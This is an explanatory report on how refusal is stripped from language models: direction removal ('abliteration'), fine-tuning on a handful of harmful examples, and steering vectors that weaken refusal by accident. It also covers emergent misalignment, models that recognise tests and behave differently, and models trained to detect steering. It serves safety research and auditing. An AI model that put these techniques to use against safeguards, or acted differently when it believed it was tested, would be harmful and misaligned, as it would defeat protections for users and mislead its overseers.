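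In this model, reasoning did little to stop the attack that someone would actually use. Anyone running a downloaded model can steer it from the first token and let it reason afresh, which is the condition that produced the 94% result. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more robust to changes in its activations alone. The 39–43% result supports that, but it depended on preserving the model's original reasoning, which an attacker has no reason to do.

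The experiment covers only one model, so others may differ, and the researchers did not test which reasoning steps caused the refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) covers four open reasoning models and suggests that their refusals are harder to locate and bypass than those of ordinary chat models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in models that do badly on safety tests, the internal refusal signal drops abruptly over the last few tokens of reasoning. Better-aligned models, such as the reasoning version of Qwen3, show little or no drop.

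Refusals are also harder to score in reasoning models. Yang and colleagues labeled 50 answers by hand and found that searching for stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84%.

### Five older and newer releases

The developer of one removal tool has reported that deleting a direction works well on older models but is "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. Young (2026) tested that claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, using five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for removing refusal by editing the weights.) The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters each, and those in the fifth were smaller.

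Young edited every model with several direction-based methods and one optimization-based method. The optimization-based method adjusts the weights so that harmful requests produce internal outputs more like those for harmless ones, without estimating a direction. Young then used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to count how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. Only 44 of these requests exactly or closely matched a prompt in the dataset Young used to search for the edits.

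The middle three columns below show the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more. The last column gives the newer model's lowest refusal rate after any of Young's main edits.

| Older → newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal (average) | After optimization-based removal | Lowest rate, newer model |
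|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | +13 | +11 | +34 | 14.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1 | +5 | −26 | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +1 | +37 | −3 | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +18 | −1 | −1 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | +16 | +17 | +14 | 18.0% |

After direction-based removal, the newer releases kept anywhere from 1 point less refusal to 37 points more than their predecessors. The OLMo pair gives the best evidence of growing resistance. Its two models refused about equally often before editing, but one direction-based method cut refusals to 3.6% in the older model and only to 65.0% in the newer one. More varied refusal openings might explain the difference, but Young did not check this by measuring stable rank. The optimization-based method still worked on the newer model, cutting its refusals to 10.8% of requests.

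The newer Mistral model refused 18 percentage points more often than its predecessor before editing and about as often afterward, so editing removed more refusal from the newer model. The result for Gemma 4 depended almost entirely on the method. After the simplest direction-based edit, it refused 90.1% of requests, slightly more than the 89.3% it refused unedited. After the optimization-based edit, it refused 0.6%. An auditor who tried only one of these edits could have concluded that the model was highly resistant or barely resistant, depending on the edit.

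The choice of requests mattered too. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 requests, all asking for malicious code, and the other 772 came from public benchmarks. After direction-based removal, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than Gemma 2's on the code requests, but 7 points lower on the benchmark requests.

Several of these differences may be noise. Young ran the search for the best edit only once on most models. Repeating the search on the smaller Qwen pair typically changed the refusal rate by 9 points, and by as much as 25. The 14-point difference between that pair's models after optimization-based removal also fell to zero. Once Young allowed for this variation, only the OLMo increase stood out under both statistical assumptions tested.

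Each search also allowed only 100 attempts and capped how far the edit could change the model's responses to harmless requests. When Young varied that cap, using the smaller set of prompts from the search, the kind of method whose effectiveness dropped more on newer models switched in three of the four larger pairs.

No human checked the judge's labels. The developer of the OLMo models also made WildGuard and used some of the same data to train both, which could have biased the largest result. With a second judge, however, the OLMo increase was 32 points instead of 37. Young also switched reasoning off, so the study does not show how the newer Qwen models behave when they reason before answering.

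### What "easy to remove" means for current models

Young's refusal rates come from one limited search, and other people have removed refusal more completely. The study also tested eight edited models that others had already published. A public copy of Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit. A public copy of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following stayed within one point of the original models' scores.

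Refusal is easy to remove from current models of around 30 billion parameters in the sense that a person with the weights can often get rid of nearly all refusals with little loss of capability. No single method, including the 2024 one, is sure to work on every model, but an attacker can keep trying until one edit works, or download a copy that someone else has made. The searches were also short, with a median time on one data-center processor of 18 minutes for a direction-based method and 81 minutes for the optimization-based one. A developer who wants to claim that a model resists removal therefore has to test it against several strong methods, because resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the others.

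As in the 2024 experiment, not every answer that avoided refusal was harmful. In the four larger pairs, a separate classifier judged about 75% of these answers harmful. There is also less evidence for the largest open-weight models, which none of these experiments covered, and for models that reason before they answer.

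## What does linear control offer safety work, and what can it break?

The operations that strip refusal from a model can also make it safer. Developers use vectors to suppress bad traits, and auditors use them to see how a model behaves when it does not recognize a test. Some of these uses work well, but a vector made for one purpose often has other effects, and in several experiments it unintentionally weakened refusals.

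### Persona vectors and preventative steering

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Chen and colleagues introduced the method for finding these vectors in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it needs only a written description of the trait. An automated procedure then applies the difference-in-means method to answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. Developers can also monitor how far the model's activations point along the vector without changing the model.

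In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it before deployment. Suppose a company wants a model to answer in French, but its French examples also contain reckless advice. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches both, because the model has to become more reckless to predict the examples well. If a recklessness vector is already shifting the activations, the weights need to change less to fit the reckless part, so training mostly teaches French. Removing the vector afterward should remove most of the recklessness.

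*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering in nine setups across five model families, including one much like this French example. Of the four existing methods compared, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea by instructing the model to show the unwanted trait during training, which fails when the model won't or can't follow the instruction. In three such setups, inoculation prompting was among the worst methods, while preventative steering worked in two of them.

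Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often kept less of the wanted one. Riché and colleagues got better average results by replacing the vector with a small trained adapter, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how large the improvement was.

Steering away from the bad trait during training can backfire. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in which this steering raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%. The proposed explanation is that training compensates for the steering, and the compensation would stay in the weights after the steering stops. The experiment had only one run per condition, but its result is what we would expect from the reasoning behind preventative steering.

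### Holding a model in its assistant role

Developers train chat models to play one character, a helpful assistant, but the models can slip into others. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They then subtracted the mean of these role averages from the average for the model's normal behavior, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis.

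The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own awareness. Other AI models played the users. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

To prevent this drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes the activations only when their component along the axis falls below a threshold τ. If v is the axis, scaled to length one, the rule is

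h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

Suppose τ is 3. If h·v is 1, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the component to 3. If h·v is 5, the minimum is 0, so the rule changes nothing. Ordinary steering would shift both activations by the same amount.

The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a harmful character. Without capping, such jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% and did not lower overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

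Even if the lowest starting rate were cut by 60%, about a quarter of the jailbreaks would still work. The researchers also picked the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result probably overstates the effect somewhat. None of the three models was at the frontier or reasoned before answering.

Capping protects only the copies of a model whose operators run it. Direction removal can be built into the weights because it treats every activation the same way, but capping can't become a simple edit to a matrix because it depends on a threshold. Providers can also steer a hosted model without their customers knowing. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 would do this in a narrow set of cases to avoid helping people build frontier AI models. According to the forum commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company reversed the decision within 48 hours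 of a strong negative reaction, and now visibly hands such requests to another model. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that an earlier version described the initial safeguards.

### Stopping narrow training from causing broad misalignment

Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow fine-tuning spoils a model's answers to unrelated questions, as in the insecure-code case. Nadaf looked for its source in Qwen2.5 14B before any such fine-tuning. He ran identical answers through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, and the resulting sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

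Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting the shared directions from the residual stream at every step. The share of broadly misaligned answers was 27.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and zero with the deletion. Deleting the same number of random directions instead gave 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share from zero to as much as 45.4%.

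However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training examples, which was giving bad advice. Its score for that behavior fell from 0.902 to zero on Nadaf's scale. The experiment therefore does not show that a developer can keep a narrow lesson while blocking its side effects. The two scores also come from the same ratings of how well-behaved each answer is, so anything that improved the answers generally would have lowered both.

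Deleting the directions was much less effective after fine-tuning. Deleting them while the finished model ran removed only 36% of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the behavior out of the weights failed. After one of these edits, the directions had to be added no more strongly than before to bring the behavior back. An attacker can often delete refusal permanently with a similar edit, so in this case removing misalignment was harder than removing a safeguard. These results come from only one model, though, and all three edits used the same method to translate the directions into weight changes.

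Researchers also disagree about whether different kinds of bad training data act through the same directions. Nadaf compared three models that others had fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found that their activations had shifted in nearly the same way. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports low similarity between the misalignment directions for different subjects, at every layer. It found these directions by comparing good and bad answers rather than by using descriptions of the speaker, which may explain the different result. If the directions are specific to a subject, a developer would need to know what was wrong with the training data before blocking its effects.

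An attacker can use such a direction too. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on insecure code, measured the average change in its activations on a fixed set of prompts, and added that change to the original model's activations. The steered model gave harmful, coherent answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, and more often overall than the fine-tuned model. Cao and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the result is better evidence that the model refuses less than that it has bad aims.

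### Making a model act as if no one is testing it

A safety test is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B could distinguish test prompts from real ones, and that the probes classified existing safety tests as tests. Anthropic reported something similar for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, though with only modest effects on the model's behavior so far.

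A model may recognize a test without ever mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in scenarios designed to tempt them into misconduct and found that most almost never mentioned being tested. If such a model recognizes a test and acts on that without saying so, auditors who read only its output will miss it.

Auditors therefore subtract a direction for evaluation awareness and run the test again. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post, reports that this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment from 0% to 8%. The results were more reassuring for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that suppressing this awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The steered model's misalignment rates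 stayed below those of two earlier, unsteered Claude models.

But steering can cause bad behavior as well as reveal it. gentic.news describes a replication of the method in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which control vectors changed the model's behavior as much as the vectors for evaluation awareness did. Cao and colleagues also cite evidence that adding random vectors can weaken refusal. So a rise from 0% to 8% doesn't show that the model had been hiding something unless control vectors of the same strength produce a smaller rise.

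A vector's name also doesn't reliably predict its effect. *Section 4b*, from the same summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that steering the model toward feeling peaceful or relaxed made it take more destructive actions, while steering it toward frustration or perfectionism made it take fewer, apparently because it deliberated more before acting.

A model could also learn to recognize steering. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of the additions with no false alarms. The fine-tuned models were also easier to steer than before. They needed special training to detect steering, but a model with this ability could treat it as another sign that it is being tested.

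Any outside group with enough hardware can run this kind of audit on an open-weight model without the provider's cooperation, which it would need for a hosted model. This is a safety advantage of open weights, although the group still needs good experimental controls to interpret what it finds.

### Fewer needless refusals, more harmful answers

Many models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting a little of the refusal direction seems an easy way to reduce these refusals. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three older chat models. The researchers computed a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying reply, and applied it to every request. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1% for Gemma 7B, from 9% to 6% for Llama 2 7B and from 2% to 0% for Llama 3 8B.

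The vector also made the models answer more harmful requests. Llama 3 8B answered 2% of the 400 requests in HarmBench without the vector and 38.5% with it. Per hundred requests of each kind, it answered two more harmless ones and about 36 more harmful ones. Gemma had needlessly refused more requests to begin with, so it had more room to improve, but it also became less safe.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a vector unrelated to refusal, which made models produce JSON, a data format that other software can read. In Llama 2 7B, it raised valid output from 61% to 74%, but also raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 0% to 11.5%. The researchers trace both cases partly to the first few tokens of the answer, where steering changed the models' predictions most. Models normally refuse at the start of a reply, so a reply that opens with an agreeable phrase or the start of a JSON file has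 already skipped that point.

A developer's steering can also make a hosted model easier to jailbreak, because the attacker does not need access to the steering vector. An automated jailbreak that used only prompts succeeded 77% of the time against Llama 2 7B without steering. That rose to about 89% when the developer had steered the model toward JSON output and to 95% when the steering was toward compliance.

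Xiong and colleagues tried to make the compliance vector weaken safety less by computing it from a mixture of harmless and harmful requests, so that it would carry information about both. In preliminary tests, the new vector weakened safety less than the original and kept its benefits.

### How reliable is steering?

Steering can also fail to produce the intended behavior. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a vector's effect varied widely and often carried over poorly to new kinds of input. In 2025, results from the AxBench benchmark raised doubts about whether steering offered any advantage over prompting.

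Steering has improved since then. Cheng and colleagues cite newer methods that train the vector instead of computing it by averaging activations, and now compete with prompting and fine-tuning.

Whether steering works better than prompting depends heavily on the behavior. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering raised scores for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, by more than 60 points over prompting. Steering also did better at producing sycophancy and power-seeking, but it scored 40 to 60 points worse for specific people and professions, such as Marie Curie or a doctor. Even among simple formats, double spacing was easy to produce and capital letters were hard.

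The behaviors that steering amplified best were thus mostly ones that developers want to get rid of. This helps both attackers and researchers who want a misbehaving model to study. Subtracting the same vectors may not suppress the behaviors equally well. For an ordinary change in tone or role, developers should usually try a prompt first and use steering only if that fails.

### Unrelated traits that change refusal

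The JSON result raises the question of how often steering affects refusal by accident. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each model they built vectors for nine traits, none explicitly about refusal, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and a survival instinct. They applied each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both as written and with two simple jailbreaks from 2023.

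Without a jailbreak, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Qwen2.5 14B was an exception to the first pattern. It answered 4% of the harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered toward self-awareness. Adding a simple jailbreak raised the figure to 80%.

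As one might expect, models steered toward sycophancy or openness agreed to more harmful requests. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights or coordination with other AI systems made models refuse more of them, which is not intuitive. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the one for self-awareness reduced them. A lower attack success rate therefore did not mean that a model was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

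### Why it happens

A steering vector changes refusal when it points partly along the refusal direction or partly against it. If v is the vector, m its strength and r the refusal direction, scaled to length one, then steering changes the activations' component along r by

m × (length of v) × cos(v, r)

The cosine is negative if v points partly against r. For example, a vector of length 5 with a cosine of −0.3, applied at strength 1.5, changes the component along r by 1.5 × 5 × (−0.3) = −2.25.

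The toy model from the 2024 experiment shows what this might do. Harmful requests there averaged 6.4 along the refusal direction and harmless ones 1.4. Suppose the model refuses anything above the midpoint, 3.9. Steering alone lowers a typical harmful request to 4.15, and a weak jailbreak alone lowers it by 2, to 4.4, so the model still refuses in both cases. Together they lower it to 2.15, and the model complies. If real models work similarly, two changes that each look harmless in testing can defeat refusal together. This fits the larger effects that Li and colleagues saw with jailbreaks.

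They tested the explanation by measuring the cosine between each trait's vector and the refusal direction, which they had found with the 2024 method. For each vector they also calculated how fast the attack success rate rose with strength:

slope = (success rate at 1.5 − success rate at −1.5) / 3

In most cases, vectors pointing against the refusal direction made attacks more successful, and vectors pointing along it made them less successful. The second column below shows how much of the variation in slope the cosine explains for one of the two jailbreaks.

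| Model | Variation explained | Average change in attack success, original vectors | Average change, repaired vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91% | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88% | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, which steering barely affected under this jailbreak, so there was little variation to explain. For that model, the cosine explained 88% under the other jailbreak and 66% with no jailbreak. Each percentage comes from only nine vectors, but the relationship held across three model families, with either jailbreak and with none.

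Li and colleagues also found that a given cosine had a larger effect in the bigger Qwen models, and concluded that these models are more sensitive to steering. That may be right, but the vectors from larger models could also be longer, which the cosine doesn't measure. Longer vectors would shift refusal further at the same cosine and strength, even if the models were no more sensitive.

### A repair that only partly works

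If the overlap causes the damage, removing it from the steering vector should help. Li and colleagues applied the removal formula to that vector, not to the model's activations. In the example above, v·r is 5 × (−0.3) = −1.5, so the repair adds 1.5r to v. The new vector has no component along the refusal direction, so adding it at any strength no longer shifts activations along that direction. Its length is √(25 − 2.25), or about 4.8, so most of the original vector remains.

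In the real models, the repair reduced the average change in attack success by only 11–25%, even though the overlap explains 85% or more of the variation. These findings are compatible because the second figure measures how well the overlap predicts which vectors do more damage, not how much of the damage it causes. A vector that points against the measured refusal direction may also point against other refusal directions, and the repair leaves those overlaps in place.

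Li and colleagues consider this likely, since several directions can control refusal. They add that later layers may recreate the shift even if the vector contains none of it when it is added to the residual stream. Removing the vector's overlap with a whole set of refusal directions might work better, but each removal takes away more of the vector and possibly more of the trait it was meant to control.

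Ordinary capability tests would not reveal the problem. In most of the cases Li and colleagues checked, steering changed scores on MMLU and a trivia test by less than 5 points, even with vectors that strongly affected refusal. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing a steered model against jailbreaks before release, and again whenever the developer changes the vector, its strength or the layer where it acts. A provider can make these tests part of its release process, but anyone who builds a product on an open-weight model can add a vector and choose whether to run them.

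## How much can fine-tuning undo without any steering?

If refusal did not correspond to any direction that a person could find and delete, no one could steer a model away from it, but someone with the weights could still fine-tune the model. If fine-tuning removes safeguards about as easily as deleting a direction does, then easy steering adds little to the risk of releasing weights. If fine-tuning is much harder, easy steering is a serious weakness in its own right.

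### Ten examples in 2023

In 2023 Meta was encouraging companies to fine-tune Llama 2 for their own products, and OpenAI had just begun selling fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affected both models' refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned the models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, then gave them 330 different requests covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that got a 5.

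Ten examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20. For Llama 2 7B, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50% and fifty raised it to 80%. Another fifty made no difference. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make the models safe. Ten different examples with no harmful content also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share, from zero to 87.3%, and no moderation system the researchers tried flagged them.

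### Why so little training is enough

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable. For each answer it tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log p₁ − log p₂ − log p₃ − …

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the answer's first token, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second token given the first, and so on. A token with a very low probability adds a lot to the loss, so training changes the model most where it gives the example's tokens the lowest probabilities.

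Safety training seems to make harmful answers surprising mainly at the start. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model writes the opening of a particular harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, after that opening, the rest with probability 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.4. Safety training could cut the opening's probability to 0.001 and leave the rest unchanged. The whole answer's probability would fall to 0.0008 and the model would look safe, but it would still finish the answer 80% of the time if something got it past the opening. When fine-tuning on that answer begins, the opening adds 6.9 to the loss and the rest only 0.2 (using natural logarithms). Fine-tuning will therefore act almost entirely on the opening, the only part that safety training changed.

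Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared how the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B predicted each token in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. A few opening words also seemed to reproduce most of the effect of safety training. The researchers made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with a stock refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

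The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions shifted most for the first tokens of the answer, as expected from the loss formula.

Developers can make safety training reach deeper into an answer. The same researchers trained the Llama model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 56.1% of the time and the retrained one 3.4%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a newer method that trains the model in stages. It suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, with much of the gain well past the opening. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still undid the retrained Llama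 model's safety training, though in several cases less completely than the original's.

### A thin layer over intact abilities

Fine-tuning that suppresses a behavior also tends to leave the underlying ability in place. Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using models small enough to examine in detail. They trained a small transformer to count letters in strings, giving it far more practice counting a's than b's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a.

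The model seems to have learned to get the right answer by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. When the researchers deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, it got better at counting a's and worse at counting b's. They called the small addition a "wrapper" around the old ability.

The researchers also trained models to write simple stories, then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a model that had never seen a twist in training. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the other model's. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. The fine-tuned model learned faster, so it had evidently kept some of its ability to write twists even when it rarely wrote them.

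These were toy models, and more forceful fine-tuning sometimes changed more of their internals, so the result leaves open whether enough training could erase an ability. It fits what Arditi and colleagues saw in base models, which already distinguished harmful from harmless requests before safety training trained them to refuse. If refusal is a wrapper too, then an attacker who fine-tunes a model to comply is mostly uncovering abilities it already had, as with direction removal.

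### Losing safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards when no one intends it. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama 2 7B's share rose from less than 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. The researchers describe a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high school students and trusts the original developer's safeguards. The company would have no reason to suspect that the tutor now answers requests the original model would have refused.

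The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. In the 2024 experiments, training Llama 2 7B to summarize conversations raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the same training raised Gemma 7B's only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on school mathematics problems had little effect on either model.

Adding refusals to the training data helps up to a point. Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 lowered it no further. Qi and colleagues' 2024 method did better by penalizing changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens of an answer. After training on summaries, Llama's attack success rate was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and its summaries scored almost as well. Even with harmful training data, the penalty kept the rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9%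 without it.

A provider that sells fine-tuning can apply such a penalty to every customer's training run, which protects the model from both deliberate and accidental damage. With an open-weight model, a careful company can choose to use the penalty to protect against accidental damage, but an attacker will train without it.

### Fine-tuning attacks since 2025

Providers have since added checks on the data that customers submit. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) still removed the safeguards from models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through commercial fine-tuning services. The newest model, GPT-4.1, took less than an hour, including about ten minutes of an engineer's time. Their most effective attack scored close to the maximum of 1 on StrongREJECT for every model in the main comparison, while several strong prompt-only jailbreaks scored below 0.6.

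Murphy and colleagues also attacked two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could remove almost all refusals, and a typical run took about 15 minutes on data-center processors. In several cases, newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones. They conclude that anyone who releases a model that others can fine-tune is also releasing its "evil twin", which is just as capable and will help with anything.

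The evidence that the twin complies with harmful requests is stronger than the evidence that it is equally capable. StrongREJECT does not check whether an answer is correct. MMLU scores held up in three of the four OpenAI models tested but fell in GPT-4.1 mini. MMLU also does not measure skill at harmful tasks.

Attackers may no longer need examples of harmful answers to fine-tune away a model's refusals. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites an attack that does this by training on a single request, with no example answer, and keeps the model's utility. Arditi and colleagues had presented not needing harmful answers as an advantage of direction removal over fine-tuning, but this attack doesn't need them either.

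### Finding abilities that a model has hidden

Evaluators use the same attacks to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with attacks that change activations or use prompts. They tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B with eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model rather than teach it to refuse. They ran 11 attacks on each of 65 models, which included partly trained versions and one public model. Five attacks used prompts, two changed activations, and four changed weights, either by fine-tuning or by deleting less important weights.

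The original model answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge. The best model from each of the eight unlearning methods answered between 24% and 32%, close to chance. The strongest prompt attack raised none of them above 39%. The strongest attack on activations or weights raised seven to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but unlearning had left it barely able to write fluent text.

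Fine-tuning was especially effective. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on biology papers without hazardous content raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Those models clearly still contained the hazardous knowledge, because one step on such papers could not have added it.

The attacks on activations used gradient descent to find a disturbance that brought the knowledge back, rather than removing a direction. This took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model. The paper's main text gives a maximum of 16 fine-tuning steps, while its appendix lists runs of up to 50. By either figure, fine-tuning took less computation than these attacks.

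Activation attacks can help evaluators predict which models will be vulnerable to a new jailbreak, because their success tended to rise and fall with that of prompt attacks. Fine-tuning is better for estimating the worst case, because on 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues ran similar tests on nine refusal-trained or uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B and found that tampering could defeat every safety-training method tested, though other models may behave differently.

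### What each attack costs

Only fine-tuning can teach a model something new. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) compares three versions of Llama 3.3 70B on the same tasks. The original scored 0.87, a version without refusals scored 0.81, and that second version scored 1.41 after further fine-tuning. The gain of 0.60 is ten times the 0.06 lost when refusals were removed, so the training did much more than repair the damage from removing them.

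The table below sets this beside the other costs.

| | Direction removal | Fine-tuning | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 256 requests, without answers | 10 to 100 requests with harmful answers, or one request without an answer in a newer attack | Arditi and colleagues; Qi and colleagues, 2023; *Fool's Gold* |
| Computing, 70 billion parameters | Under $5 | Under $200 in 2023 | Arditi and colleagues; *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* |
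| Skill | Editing a few matrices, with no training run | Ordinary training, with about ten minutes of an engineer's time for GPT-4.1 | Young; Murphy and colleagues |
| Lost utility | MMLU falls from 79.9% to 79.8% in Llama 3 70B | MMLU roughly steady in three OpenAI models, lower in a fourth | Arditi and colleagues; Murphy and colleagues |
| New skill | None (task score of 0.81, against 0.87 before) | Task score rises to 1.41 | *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* |

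The figures come from different models and years, so they allow only order-of-magnitude comparisons at best. For a 70-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning cost about 40 times as much as direction removal, but most people who could run a model that large could afford either attack. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for stress-testing safeguards, classifies both direction removal and training with low-rank adapters as compute-efficient.

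Fine-tuning probably compares better with direction removal than it did in 2024. The simplest form of direction removal fails on some newer models, so an attacker may have to search for an edit that works.

### Who would be stopped if steering were impossible?

Arditi and colleagues accepted that their method made open-weight models slightly easier to jailbreak. But they argued that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people already knew how to jailbreak these models by fine-tuning them. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards by fine-tuning it long enough on enough data, so a defense can at best make this onerous.

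An attacker will choose the cheapest method that works:

cost of an attack = the lower of (cost of direction removal, cost of fine-tuning)

Using the table's figures for a large model, the cheapest attack is steering, which costs $5. If steering were impossible, the cheapest would be fine-tuning, at $200. That would stop only people who could steer a model but lacked the money, skill, hardware or harmful training examples to fine-tune it. Everyone else would switch to fine-tuning. On this argument, easy steering makes attacks cheaper, but they would be possible without it.

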